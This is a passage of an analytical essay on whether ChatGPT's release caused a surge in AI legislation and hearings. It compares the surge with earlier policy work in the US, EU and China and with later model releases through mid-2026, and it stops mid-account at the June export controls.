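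News coverage grew even faster. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) reports a tenfold rise in media attention, from a level that was already historically high. It covers 5,846 articles from 18 popular English-language news sites, published in the six months before and the six months after the launch. The tenfold figure is probably too large, because the articles came from Google searches for three terms, and one of them, "ChatGPT", could hardly have turned up anything published before the product existed. The paper also notes signs that Google gives more weight to recent results.

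Ryazanov and colleagues write that public interest in AI, measured by Google searches, reached levels "several orders of magnitude higher" than in the year before. Google Trends reports searches on a relative scale from 0 to 100, which cannot reliably show a difference that large. Interest certainly rose a great deal, but we should not use this source to estimate how many times higher it was.

The timing of the coverage also makes it harder to treat the shock as a single event. *Mapping ChatGPT in Mainstream Media to Unravel Jobs and Diversity Challenges* (2023) found a sharp increase in headlines from December 2022 to March 2023. During those months, Microsoft relaunched its Bing search engine with OpenAI's technology, OpenAI released GPT-4, and Google opened its chatbot Bard to a limited number of users. By the time most committees held their 2023 hearings, members had seen several launches.

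### Measuring a break in a trend

To decide whether activity rose *because of* an event, we need an estimate of what would have happened without it. An interrupted time series makes that estimate by extending the earlier trend. Researchers fit an equation to the data from before and after the event:

*Y = a + b × T + c × D + d × P + error*

*Y* is the amount of activity in a given period and *a* is the starting level. The other terms work as follows:

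- *T* is the time since the series began, so *b* is the slope of the trend before the event.
- *D* is 0 before the event and 1 afterwards, so *c* is the size of the immediate jump.
- *P* is 0 until the event and then counts the time since it, so *d* is the change in slope.

If *b* is 3 and *d* is −5, for example, activity rose by 3 per year before the event and fell by 2 per year after the initial jump.

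On the elapsed-time view, *b* should be positive, and *c* and *d* should be close to zero. On the shock view, *c* should be large and positive, and *d* should be negative. On the combined view, the signs for adopted policies should be the same as on the shock view, but *c* should be larger where more proposals were ready. We can't test this difference with a single series. If *c* is near zero and *d* is positive, activity sped up without jumping. That could happen if governments were responding to steady technical progress, or if a shock had occurred but the policies took a year or more to produce.

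*Understanding Users' Security, Privacy, and Trust Concerns in Healthcare AI Systems* (2026) applies this method to online discussions of medical AI. It estimates that weekly discussions jumped by about 26 when ChatGPT was released, and that the slope of the trend then changed by −1.2 discussions a week. If the earlier trend was flat and the slope change continued, the jump would disappear after about 22 weeks. But each model used only 16 weekly observations, and the estimated slope change could be due to chance.

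The same study found a slightly larger jump, of about 30 discussions a week, using 31 December 2022 as the event date. That date was for Med-PaLM, a medical language model from Google that the public could not use at the time. The two dates are a month apart, so the analyses almost certainly share many of the same weeks, and a single rise could produce both results. This method can detect a change near a chosen date, but it can't show that the researchers chose the right event.

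One useful check is to test dates when nothing important should have happened. *Did ChatGPT or Copilot use alter the style of internet news headlines?* (2025) fitted 350 such models to measurements of headline style. When the researchers tested the dates of earlier language models, they also found lasting changes after GPT-1, GPT-2, GPT-3 and Gopher. Few journalists can have used Gopher to write headlines, because as far as the researchers knew, it had never had a public web page. With hundreds of tests, some apparent effects will occur by chance, and slow changes in the news business could produce others.

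### The witness counts

The number of witnesses rose from 5 in 2017 to 18 in 2022, an average increase of 2.6 a year. At that rate, there would have been about 21 in 2023. The actual number was 131, about 110 more than the trend predicts. Assuming constant percentage growth instead raises the prediction only to 23.

This calculation is rough, and the earlier years did not follow a straight line. Stanford HAI describes the number as rising gradually until 2019. It was then flat from 2020 to 2022. Six annual totals are too few to establish the shape of the trend or how much the count normally varies from year to year. When the usual total is around 18, a few extra hearings by one committee can change it noticeably. Annual totals also can't show exactly when the break occurred, so anything that happened from early 2023 onwards could have caused it. By comparison, *Large Language Lovers* (2026)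 used daily data to measure how an online community of people with AI companions reacted to the release of GPT-5. Monthly witness counts would be a considerable improvement here.

Still, doubling the trend's prediction from 21 witnesses to 42 would leave almost 90 unexplained. In this series, elapsed time falls far short of explaining the jump, and the flat years before it are also evidence against the elapsed-time view.

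The evidence about decay is much weaker. A best-fit line through the three later years falls by 14.5 witnesses a year, which is half the difference between 131 in 2023 and 102 in 2025. The 2024 count doesn't affect the slope because it is the middle of three evenly spaced points. The count seems to have fallen to 70 or 80 in 2024 and then partly recovered, which a single shock that fades at a constant rate cannot produce. With a half-life of six months, the extra 110 witnesses of 2023 would have shrunk to about 7 by 2025, but the actual excess over the old trend that year was about 76.

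Later shocks or the congressional calendar could explain the recovery. In election years such as 2024, members spend more time campaigning and less time in committee. A fairer comparison is between 2023 and 2025, each the first year of a new Congress, which shows a 22% decline. Congressional attention seems to have settled well above its old level, much as Downs predicted for problems that have been through his issue-attention cycle.

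### Why state laws kept rising

State laws followed a different pattern from hearings. The main change seems to be in the equation's slope, though the missing figures for 2021 and 2022 prevent a proper estimate of the jump. The number of new laws per year rose from 49 to 131 in 2024, the second year after ChatGPT's release.

A delay of that length is compatible with the shock view. Most state legislatures begin their sessions in January and finish by early summer. A legislator who first used ChatGPT in December 2022 had a few weeks to prepare a bill for 2023, but a full year for 2024. This explains less well why the number rose again in 2025, when the original shock was more than two years old.

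The further rise was fairly small, however, and part of it may be due to the timing of legislative sessions. Texas passed 12 AI laws in 2025 but probably few or none of the 131 passed in 2024, because its legislature holds regular sessions only in odd-numbered years. Without Texas, the 2025 total would be 138. A change in how Stanford HAI collected the data between editions could account for the rest. It is safer to say that states kept passing laws at a high rate than that the rate was still rising.

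The rate may have stayed high so long after the launch partly because legislators can reuse earlier bills. *AI Watermarking* (2026) examined 43 measures on labelling AI-generated content, mostly from American states, of which 7 became law. Most of the others lapsed when the legislative session ended, and legislators can reintroduce such bills in the next one. States also copy from each other. Pham and colleagues found that one model bill, written by an advocacy group, shared substantial language with 11 other bills in Congress and several states. The news outlet Recorded Future News had already linked six state bills to another model bill, reportedly developed by the human resources company Workday, and Pham and colleagues identified a seventh, from Oklahoma.

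The task forces may also have mattered. According to *Regulating AI*, 31 states have set up committees to study AI, and 18 of those committees have published reports. *Regulating AI* also cites earlier research which found that states with such committees were more likely to pass consumer protection laws. We can't conclude that the committees caused those laws, since a state that cares about AI is likely to do both. But reintroduced bills, copied text and committee reports all take time to build up. The state figures suggest that elapsed time can matter a great deal after a shock, even if it produced few laws before one.

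### How much of the rise is real?

Keyword counts can miss AI policy activity or include unrelated activity. Stanford HAI's state total would miss a law that restricts automated hiring decisions without using the phrase "artificial intelligence", and Stanford HAI gives a general warning about such omissions. *Hearings*, an anonymous online tracker, can include unrelated meetings because it lists congressional meetings with AI in the title or the committee's name. Its entries for May 2026 include a hearing called "Court Packing: A Threat to the Supreme Court's Legitimacy", apparently only because the House subcommittee responsible for courts also has artificial intelligence in its name. Stanford HAI does not necessarily make this mistake, but any method that relies on committee names will count more AI activity once committees start adding AI to their names.

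Relabelling is a harder problem because the people who write the bills do it themselves. Legislators were already arguing about facial recognition, privacy and biased algorithms, and after ChatGPT a sponsor who wanted publicity had good reason to call the same proposal an AI bill. Some of the measured rise must therefore be old activity under a new name. The mix of witnesses gives this some support. Between 2017 and 2025, 113 witnesses testified on general AI governance and 74 on national security, a subject on which committees would have held plenty of hearings anyway. To measure relabelling, researchers could choose a fixed list of subjects and count every bill on them from 2018 onwards, whatever words the bills use. If the total stayed level while the share mentioning AI rose, most of the increase in AI bills would be due to relabelling.

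The start of a new Congress in January 2023 affects some series more than others. Pending bills lapse when a Congress ends, so sponsors often reintroduce them at the start of the next one. Members therefore file more bills in the first year of a Congress, such as 2023, than in the last, such as 2022. This could account for a substantial part of the rise from 88 to 181 federal bills. Republicans also took control of the House in January 2023, and the new committee chairs had their own agendas. But new Congresses also began in 2019 and 2021, and neither brought close to 131 witnesses.

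Changes between editions of the AI Index create a different kind of false trend. *LLMs in Interpreting Legal Documents* (2025) quotes an earlier edition that covered 128 countries and found 148 AI-related laws from 2016 to 2023. The 2026 edition covers only the G20 and uses a different method, and its country totals add up to 96 laws through 2025. Comparing the two totals could wrongly suggest that the number of laws fell. The same caution applies, to a lesser degree, to the state and federal rows in the table above.

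Most of these faults matter more for small changes than for large ones. Relabelling and the legislative calendar together might explain a doubling of federal bills, but they are much less likely to explain a sevenfold rise in witnesses in one year, especially when four legislatures with different calendars all talked more about AI at the same time.

### What would a comparison with other technologies add?

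None of these series shows what would have happened to AI policy without ChatGPT. Another technology could serve as a rough comparison. Researchers could subtract the change in hearings on, say, quantum computing from the change in hearings on AI over the same period. Anything that affected technology policy in general, such as energetic new committee chairs or growing hostility to large technology companies, would appear in both and cancel out.

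This could change our view of some results but probably not others. If activity on other technologies had also doubled between 2022 and 2023, the doubling of federal AI bills would need no special explanation, but most of the rise in witnesses would still need one.

The comparison topic would need to be one without a shock of its own. Cryptocurrency would be a poor choice because the exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, the month ChatGPT was released. FTX's customers lost access to billions of dollars, which gave Congress good reason to hold hearings on cryptocurrency.

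Stanford HAI's counts and Hatz and colleagues' surveys do not include such a comparison. The R Street Institute offered an informal one in 2023, arguing that AI had crowded out other technology bills in Congress, including a privacy bill that had made progress in the previous session and proposed national rules for driverless cars. Its analysts gave no counts to support this judgement, which they used to argue for more modest AI legislation. R Street also acknowledged that driverless-car bills faced opposition from special interests, so they might have stalled anyway.

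If R Street is right, some of the new AI activity replaced work on other subjects instead of adding to the total. Privacy and driverless cars would then be misleading comparisons. If privacy hearings fell by ten because committees had switched to AI, subtracting the change in privacy hearings from the change in AI hearings would add ten to the estimated effect on AI. Researchers could reduce the problem by choosing comparison subjects that belong to different committees and by checking whether the total number of technology hearings rose.

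## What had governments done about AI before ChatGPT?

Counts of bills and hearings understate what governments had done about AI by 30 November 2022, because an international agreement or a long drafting process adds little to any year's total. This earlier work is the best evidence for the elapsed-time view. If officials had already written most of what later became AI law, the years before ChatGPT mattered more than the 2023 jump in those counts suggests.

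### Principles, guidance and export controls

In May 2019 the members of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich democracies, and six other countries agreed on principles for AI. The principles call for AI that respects human rights, works safely and has someone accountable for it. They are not legally binding, but the EU modelled the definition of an AI system in its AI Act on the OECD's definition, as revised in November 2023.

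The US National AI Initiative Act came into force on 1 January 2021. It coordinated federal research, set up a White House office and gave the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) two years to develop a voluntary framework for managing AI risks. Congress passed it as part of the annual defence bill, over a veto by President Trump that was unrelated to AI. In Kingdon's terms, the annual bill was a policy window that opened on schedule, so the proposal did not have to wait for an event.

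NIST asked for comments in July 2021, published drafts in March and August 2022, and released the finished framework on 26 January 2023, eight weeks after ChatGPT. The deadline in the 2021 law explains the timing, and the August draft already had the framework's four main parts. A researcher who sorted policies by date might wrongly credit the shock. NIST added a supplement on generative AI in 2024, after President Biden requested one in an executive order.

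The export controls of 7 October 2022 were much stricter. The Commerce Department required licences to sell China the most advanced AI chips and much of the equipment for making them. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, soon offered Chinese customers a version with slower connections between chips, which fell outside the limits. The department tightened the limits in October 2023 to cover such products. Although this revision came after ChatGPT, the loophole is enough to explain it.

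Before ChatGPT, the federal government had a binding rule about who could buy AI chips, but almost no binding rules on what American companies could build or release. The AI Initiative Act gave duties to federal agencies, and companies were free to ignore NIST's framework.

### What the states passed, and who asked for it

State legislatures were more active. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff) reports more than 150 state AI bills from 2019 to 2022. *Investigating the politics and content of US State artificial intelligence legislation* (Parinandi, Crosson and colleagues, 2024) found 181 from 2018 to August 2022, of which only 27 became law. Many of the bills set up study committees or promoted local industry, and Jacobson and colleagues found just five enacted measures that regulated the use of AI.

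About 15% of the bills in the earlier database passed. Virginia Commonwealth University counted nearly 900 state AI bills from 2019 to 2024, of which 142, or about 16%, passed. If these figures are comparable, ChatGPT led to many more bills without much improving each bill's chances. That would count somewhat against the combined view, since the extra attention should have raised the pass rate. The comparison is weak, though, because the periods overlap and the two counts may use different definitions of an AI bill. Hatz and colleagues' figures for 2023 alone imply a pass rate of only 7%.

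Parinandi and colleagues also tried to explain which states acted and when. They recorded a 0 for each year in which a state had not yet adopted an AI law and a 1 for the year it adopted its first, after which the state left the dataset. They then estimated how the chance of a 1 changed with the state's economy, politics and population, and with the calendar year. A second version let states adopt more than one law. The main results were:

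- Adoption became more likely as the years passed.
- It became less likely when unemployment or inflation was higher, perhaps because legislators did not want to be seen promoting a technology that voters associate with job losses.
- States with larger economies, and states where Democrats controlled the whole government, were somewhat more likely to adopt, but the evidence for both was weaker.
- A neighbouring state's adoption made no detectable difference.

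The first result is the most direct statistical support for the elapsed-time view. A similar analysis of bill *proposals* also found that they increased over time and were more numerous in states that had already considered more AI bills, as we would expect if legislators learn from earlier attempts.

But the evidence for the time trend is weaker than it looks. The analysis used national inflation, which was the same for every state in a given year, so it had only about six years from which to estimate both an upward trend and a downward effect of inflation. Inflation was also highest at the end of the period, so a steady rise held back by inflation would look much like a rise that had levelled off by 2022. Steady progress in AI itself could also explain a smooth rise.

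Judging by the individual laws, interest groups seem to have mattered at least as much as learning. In 2019 Idaho became the first state to regulate the algorithms that help courts decide whom to release before trial. The head of the American Bail Coalition, a trade group for companies that insure bail bonds, was central to drafting the bill. Those companies lose business when courts release people without bail, which the algorithms make easier. The bill's sponsor first wanted to require proof that the algorithms were free of bias, but after objections he settled for public access to the data behind them. The legislature passed that version unanimously.

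Colorado's 2021 law on algorithms in insurance passed on a party-line vote. Ten insurance associations opposed the bill or asked for major changes, while twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups supported it. A bill restricting facial recognition won more Republican support a year later. Six academics backed it, and its only opponents were one industry association and a representative of Clearview AI, a facial recognition company with little lobbying experience.

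Parinandi drew a similar distinction in the Niskanen Center podcast *Making AI policy* (2025). He said consumer groups were the main promoters of consumer protection laws, while large companies, including technology firms, were the main promoters of laws meant to attract investment. He found no sign that states were copying each other's AI laws in this period. Pham and colleagues did find shared text in bills from after ChatGPT's release, so some of the ways AI laws spread between states may have developed only once demand for them grew.

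Some state legislators in both parties already supported regulating AI a year before ChatGPT. Jacobson and colleagues surveyed state legislators in late 2021 and early 2022, and 65% said it was better to start regulating AI now than to wait. Republicans and Democrats did not differ significantly. However, only 129 of the 7,355 legislators they emailed took part, and those interested in AI were probably more likely to reply, so 65% is likely too high an estimate for legislators as a whole.

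### The EU's AI Act up to November 2022

The EU's AI Act is a better test than the state laws because its successive drafts show what legislators had agreed on before the shock. The European Commission proposes EU laws. The European Parliament and the Council of the EU, which represents national governments, then amend the proposal separately and negotiate a common text.

Ursula von der Leyen promised AI legislation in July 2019, before she took office as president of the European Commission. The Commission published a policy paper in February 2020 and proposed the law on 21 April 2021. The final law kept the proposal's basic structure. The draft banned a few uses of AI, such as social scoring by public authorities, and imposed detailed duties on high-risk uses, such as software for choosing job applicants. It also required chatbots to tell people that they were talking to a machine. *Demystifying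 the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) traces the draft's compliance checks to EU product safety law. Fines could reach €30 million or 6% of annual turnover, according to Arthur Cox's *The EU's New Regulation on Artificial Intelligence* (2021).

The Commission had left out general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can do many different tasks, because its proposal sorted AI systems by what people used them for. A system with no particular purpose has no obvious place in that scheme. For example, the same language model might be used to write birthday cards and to screen job applicants.

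Member states began to deal with this problem a year before ChatGPT. Open Future's *AI Act and Open Source*, a history of the relevant provisions, shows how the Council's position changed as its presidency passed from one country to the next:

- In November 2021 Slovenia proposed that general-purpose systems should not, as such, fall under the Act. A company that used one for a high-risk purpose would be responsible for complying.
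- In May 2022 France proposed putting some of the duties on the original developer if its system might be used in a high-risk way.
- In September 2022 the Czech Republic kept general-purpose systems in the law but left the details to later rules from the Commission, which would first have to study the likely effects.

These changes drew a good deal of lobbying, which already included most of the main arguments of 2023. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology, argued that developers should bear responsibility because other companies could not fix faults in a system they had not built. Ten industry associations replied in BSA's *A Balanced Approach to General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act*, and warned elsewhere that the French approach would hurt open-source developers, who publish their software for anyone to use. The US government told the EU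 that some of the proposed duties would be impossible to meet, since a developer might not know how its customers used the system.

Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, EU Council adopts its position for future interinstitutional negotiations* reports that national governments' representatives agreed on the Council's text on 18 November 2022, twelve days before ChatGPT came out. Ministers formally adopted it on 6 December, six days after the release, but the provisions on general-purpose AI had not changed since September. Like NIST's framework, the text was not a response to ChatGPT, though its official date makes that look possible.

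Parliament had done less. The two members leading its work, Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, published a draft report in April 2022 that contained no amendments on general-purpose AI. Parliament's legal affairs committee proposed a limited set of duties in September, but its opinion was only advisory.

### What changed in the Act after ChatGPT

*Comparative Global AI Regulation* says ChatGPT caught EU policymakers off guard. Its popularity does seem to have surprised them, but national governments had already been discussing the underlying issue for a year. Open Future describes that earlier discussion as relatively marginal to the EU's AI Act, and ChatGPT made it central.

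The biggest changes began in Parliament. In April 2023, a small group of members worked out new rules for generative AI in 11 days, according to interviews in The Express Tribune. Copyright became a core part of the draft. Parliament adopted its full position on 14 June, including duties for developers of *foundation models* (large models that others can adapt to many tasks). *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024) calls this the first version of the Act to take full account of the recent developments in general-purpose AI.

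Several governments, including those of France and Germany, challenged Parliament's approach that autumn. The compromise put light duties on all general-purpose models and heavier ones on the most powerful. A Commission official had suggested such a division in early October, before anyone had chosen a threshold. In December the negotiators set it at 10²⁵ computing operations used to train the model. By outside estimates, the model behind the original ChatGPT fell below that threshold and GPT-4 above it, so the heavier duties applied to a level of capability that the public first saw in 2023.

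| Part of the final law | Before ChatGPT | Added or strengthened afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Bans and high-risk uses | In the 2021 proposal | More bans, and revised lists of high-risk uses |
| Disclosure | Chatbots and deepfakes covered in 2021 | Developers must make AI-generated content detectable by software |
| General-purpose AI | Partly covered by the Council's text, with details left for later | Direct duties on developers, including documentation and a summary of training data |
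| Copyright | No specific duty for model developers | Developers need a policy for complying with copyright law |
| Most powerful models | No separate category | Risk assessment, testing and incident reporting |
| Enforcement | National authorities and a European board | A central AI Office that supervises general-purpose models |

Not every addition in the last column was a response to ChatGPT. Parliament wanted broader bans more because of policing and surveillance, and might have secured them anyway. ChatGPT's clearest effect was the direct duties on model developers. Without it, the EU would probably still have passed an AI Act, and the Act would probably have addressed general-purpose AI, but it might only have told the Commission to work out the details later.

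ChatGPT didn't clearly speed up the EU's AI Act. The Act took 37 months from proposal to the Council's final approval in May 2024, and 19 of those months came before ChatGPT. By comparison, the EU's data protection law took 51 months and its Digital Services Act, which covers online platforms, took 22. ChatGPT may have made politicians keener to finish the AI Act, but it also gave them more to disagree about. General-purpose AI was one of the most disputed subjects in the final negotiations, whose last round lasted 36 hours.

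The AI Act was already moving through the legislature, so the shock mainly affected what went into it. With the 1962 drug law, the scandal mainly helped secure the votes and determined when the law passed. The combined view therefore needs to allow for a shock changing a proposal that was going to pass anyway, as well as giving a stalled proposal a chance to pass.

Gstrein and colleagues argue that the Act marks a shift from reactive to proactive regulation. That description fits the Commission's proposal and the 2022 drafts, but it fits the chapter on general-purpose models less well, because legislators wrote most of that chapter's duties after a product had surprised them.

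### The same story about a new technology

Parliament's text changed considerably, but Goldmann and Plümer found that its narratives about AI hardly did. According to CAIS, those narratives featured heroes and beneficiaries and covered subjects as different as surveillance and global competition.

The finding helps explain how members could write new rules in 11 days. Parliament had held a view for years on whether the EU should regulate AI and whether regulation could work, so members only had to extend an existing approach to another kind of system. A legislature without that shared view might have spent months debating whether to act at all.

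However, ChatGPT may still have had a large effect on the law even though the narratives stayed stable. Someone who believes in coordinated regulation could support no duties for model developers or dozens of them. Formal documents may also understate how much politicians' thinking changed, since the people who write them often reuse earlier language. The study is good evidence that the EU's basic approach predates ChatGPT, but the successive drafts of the law are better evidence of what ChatGPT's release added to it.

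### China's rules

China provides a second test, with less time between its rules from before ChatGPT and those from after. Before ChatGPT's release, its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, had led work on two sets of binding rules for algorithms.

The rules on recommendation algorithms, which decide what people see in apps, came into force in March 2022. They let users turn off personalised recommendations and required companies with influence over public opinion to register their algorithms with the government. The regulator adopted rules on synthetic media on 25 November 2022, five days before ChatGPT's release, but did not publish them until 11 December. These rules required labels on realistic artificial content and made companies check users' identities. They covered text as well as images and video, and their definition of synthetic media explicitly included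 question-and-answer dialogue, so they applied to chatbots.

The Chinese regulator nonetheless wrote new rules for generative AI. It published a draft on 11 April 2023, less than five months after ChatGPT's release and less than one month after the Chinese company Baidu had presented its own chatbot. The final version, dated 10 July, came into force in August. It added duties concerning training data, intellectual property and the people who label data for AI systems. For labels on generated images and video, it referred companies to the synthetic media rules, and it used the existing registry for algorithms. The regulator had softened the draft. For example, the final rules did not apply to systems that companies developed without offering them to the Chinese public.

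This seems to fit the combined view, since the new rules respond to the shock but rely on earlier ones. Their speed is weaker evidence of the shock's effect than it first seems. The regulator took about four months to turn its draft on recommendation algorithms into final rules, ten months for synthetic media and three for generative AI, so the post-ChatGPT rules were the fastest by only about a month. An agency that already knows how to write and enforce such rules can apparently work quickly without a shock like ChatGPT.

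China also adopted binding rules on generative AI well before the EU did, but this does not show that it was better prepared, because a Chinese agency can issue rules without persuading an elected parliament or 27 national governments. Measuring what preparation contributed would require comparing China with a regulator that had similar powers but, unlike China, no earlier rules on algorithms.

### Was it time, or scandal and rivalry?

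One objection to treating all this as evidence for the elapsed-time view is that governments had reasons to act between 2019 and 2022 besides their growing knowledge of AI. *Bridging the Gap* (Stix and Maas, 2021) argues that high-profile incidents involving discrimination, secrecy or surveillance had already driven changes in AI policy. Its examples include the British government's algorithm for sorting visa applications, California's law requiring some bots to identify themselves, and Illinois's law on AI in video job interviews.

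The British example is persuasive because the government stopped using the algorithm in 2020 after campaigners sued, alleging that it discriminated by nationality. The Illinois example is weaker. Jacobson and colleagues found that the bill passed its House committee without debate or witnesses, and that its supporters presented it as a simple matter of notice and consent. The legislature doesn't seem to have been responding to a scandal, though worries about surveillance came up later on the House floor.

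Scandals also influenced policy in China. In September 2020 a magazine investigation described how delivery apps set such short delivery times that drivers broke traffic laws to meet them. The recommendation rules later included protections for such workers. The origins of the synthetic media rules fit the elapsed-time view even less well. A face-swapping app called ZAO became very popular in China in 2019, and within days officials summoned the company behind it to discuss privacy and security. That was a small capability shock, so even rules that predate ChatGPT may partly be a response to an earlier shock.

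Rivalry between states explains much of the rest. The United States restricted chip exports to keep the most advanced AI from China's military, and supporters of the AI Initiative Act presented it as a way to maintain America's lead. In July 2017 China published a national plan to become the world's main centre for AI by 2030. Two months earlier AlphaGo, a program from the British company DeepMind, had beaten the world's top-ranked player of the board game Go in a match held in a Chinese town. Officials must have started on such a large plan before the match, but AlphaGo's 2016 victory over a South Korean champion had already drawn enormous attention in China.

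The objection therefore succeeds against the purest version of the elapsed-time view, in which governments act because they have had time to learn, since most of the binding measures had a more specific cause. But most of those causes do not support the shock view either. A biased visa algorithm is evidence of harm rather than of a new ability, and the bail insurers in Idaho were protecting their business. Before ChatGPT, governments seem to have acted on AI mainly when it involved something they already cared about, such as discrimination, crime or China. This also helps explain why the early measures were so scattered.

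The 2022 drafts on general-purpose AI are the hardest to reconcile with the objection. France proposed its rules in May 2022, before the public release of Stable Diffusion and six months before ChatGPT. No well-known scandal had involved such systems. Specialists had been able to use OpenAI's GPT-3 since 2020, and some of them noticed that a law organised around particular uses would not cover it. They told governments, which changed their drafts. The resulting provisions were vague, and industry might have weakened them further, but officials had correctly identified the gap before most voters had any reason to ask about it.

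## Was it the new capability that moved governments, or what came with it?

ChatGPT's release gave governments several possible reasons to act at once. It displayed a new ability, millions of people tried it within weeks, newspapers covered it heavily, and experts and companies soon began pressing officials for rules. Events with only some of these features can help show which ones mattered. Some were capability jumps that few people could try, while others involved harm or warnings but no new ability. No two of these events differ in only one respect, so other differences could also explain why governments responded differently.

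### A large step with few users

OpenAI described GPT-3 in a paper published on 28 May 2020. The model had 175 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), more than a hundred times as many as its predecessor. In one of OpenAI's tests, people correctly judged whether a short news article was written by GPT-3 or a human about 52% of the time, hardly better than guessing. GPT-3 was a much bigger technical advance than ChatGPT, which OpenAI built two years later from a similar kind of model using methods it had already published.

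Official interest in AI barely rose after GPT-3. The number of witnesses at congressional AI hearings stayed flat from 2020 to 2022. The European Commission's proposal for the AI Act, published almost eleven months after the GPT-3 paper, left out general-purpose systems. OpenAI admitted developers through a waiting list until November 2021, so most people encountered GPT-3 only in news stories or inside other companies' products.

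The releases of GPT-3 and ChatGPT differed in more than the number of users. GPT-3 arrived during a pandemic and an American election, when legislators had little time for anything else. It was also harder to use, because it continued whatever text it was given and often failed to follow instructions. OpenAI had largely corrected this by the time it released ChatGPT. Making the model easier to use was itself a technical improvement, though a small one by the usual measures. The comparison is good evidence that a large advance is not enough to move governments, but it doesn't show how much of ChatGPT's effect came from free access and how much from its improved ability to follow instructions.

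Even with ChatGPT, the first official responses were modest. In January 2023 New York City's public schools restricted access to it, and Ted Lieu introduced a congressional resolution that ChatGPT had written. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, did not testify to the Senate until 16 May. On 31 March, Italy's data protection authority became the first Western regulator to block ChatGPT, soon after a fault had exposed some users' chat titles and payment details. The authority relied on existing privacy law, and OpenAI restored access in late April. The authority was responding to the handling of personal data, which would have mattered much less if few Italians had been using ChatGPT.

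### Did DeepSeek push governments towards restraint or speed?

On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through a problem in steps before answering. R1 roughly matched OpenAI's o1, which had been available in some form since September 2024 without causing a similar reaction among officials. Because their abilities were similar, comparing R1 with o1 is closer to a controlled comparison than comparing GPT-3 with ChatGPT. But R1 was Chinese, free to use and free to download, and DeepSeek reported a very low training cost for the model it was built on. Within a week DeepSeek's app topped Apple's American download chart. On 27 January the chipmaker Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value, and President Trump called DeepSeek a wake-up call for American industry.

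Governments quickly restricted the app. Italy's regulator blocked it on 30 January, Texas banned it from state devices the next day, and Australia and Taiwan soon barred it from government systems. In early February, two members of the House introduced a bill to ban it from federal devices. These measures concerned Chinese access to data and would have done little about the risks of powerful AI in general.

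Domestic developers faced political pressure to move faster. In February, Vice President JD Vance warned against excessive regulation at an international summit in Paris, and the European Commission dropped a proposed law on AI liability. DeepSeek's R1 probably strengthened a policy that governments had already chosen, since most of this shift had begun earlier. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* recounts that Trump revoked President Biden's order on AI safety testing on the first day of his second term and replaced it three days later, both before the market fell. In Europe, a report by Mario Draghi had urged lighter rules in September 2024 to improve competitiveness.

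R1 produced some policy activity, as the shock view predicts, but that view doesn't predict which direction policy will move. An advance by a rival can make officials less willing to restrain their own companies, even if it also makes them more worried about the technology.

### A capability the public could not use

Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. The model was exceptionally good at finding weaknesses in software. Anthropic kept it from the public and, under a scheme called Project Glasswing, gave access to selected companies, including Apple and Google, so that they could improve their defences first.

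Less than three weeks earlier, on 20 March, the White House had published a framework for AI legislation that aimed to leave American companies largely free to compete with Chinese ones. GZERO Media's *Could Mythos prompt Trump admin U-turn on AI regulation?* reports that three days after the Mythos announcement, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell hastily convened finance leaders to discuss the danger to banks. It also reports that the administration met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 17 April and afterwards sounded far more conciliatory towards him. According to Platformer, the White House then opposed Anthropic's plan to expand access from roughly 50 companies to 120.

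The change of tone was remarkable because the two sides had been fighting since February. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Anthropic had refused contract terms that would let the Pentagon use its models for any lawful purpose, because it wanted exceptions for autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, and the Pentagon declared the company a "supply chain risk".

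Few officials can have tried Mythos before they reacted to it. Even the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the main federal body for defending civilian networks, had no access when GZERO Media published its account. Officials were relying on what Anthropic and its partners told them. Governments therefore reacted to Mythos without mass use, although mass use seems to have mattered a great deal for ChatGPT. One likely reason is that Mythos threatened something specific that the Treasury already protected. Officials who had worried for years about attacks on banks could see why it mattered without trying it. Anthropic also made its claim more believable by withholding a product it could have sold, though sceptics could see the same decision as clever marketing.

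Other pressures had been building too. GZERO Media points to voters' fear of losing their jobs and their anger about data centres, which many blamed for higher energy bills. These gradual pressures may have made the White House more willing to change course, but they can't explain why a bank meeting took place three days after the announcement.

### The order that Trump cancelled and then signed

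By May the administration had drafted an executive order on AI and cybersecurity. It invited company leaders to a signing on 21 May, then called it off about three hours beforehand. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), in *AI Governance by Phone Call*, report that David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had telephoned the president that morning to object. Görgen (2026), in *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal*, cites a newspaper report that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Elon Musk also spoke to Trump. Trump said he did not want to endanger America's lead over China.

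The draft was mild. It let developers choose whether to give the government access to their most capable models for 90 days before launch, and it expressly ruled out compulsory licensing. Trump signed a version on 2 June, eight weeks after the Mythos announcement. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) keeps the ban on compulsory licensing and lets developers give the government up to 30 days of access before they share a model with other trusted partners. The National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to be covered. Most of the order concerns the government's own defences, including faster hiring of security staff and a clearing house for software flaws.

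Much of this existed before Mythos. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) was already testing some developers' models before release. Frazier and Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, had also proposed a similar arrangement for early access. Mythos made these ideas urgent enough to reach the president, as the combined view would predict. People with direct access to him still nearly stopped the order, and it isn't clear whether their objections also led to the shorter access period.

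### What triggered the June export controls?

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. Mythos 5 went to trusted partners, while Fable 5, which had safeguards to block dangerous requests, was open to anyone. Three days later, at 5:21 pm on a Friday, Anthropic received a Commerce Department directive that prohibited any foreign national from accessing either model, including the company's own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everybody.

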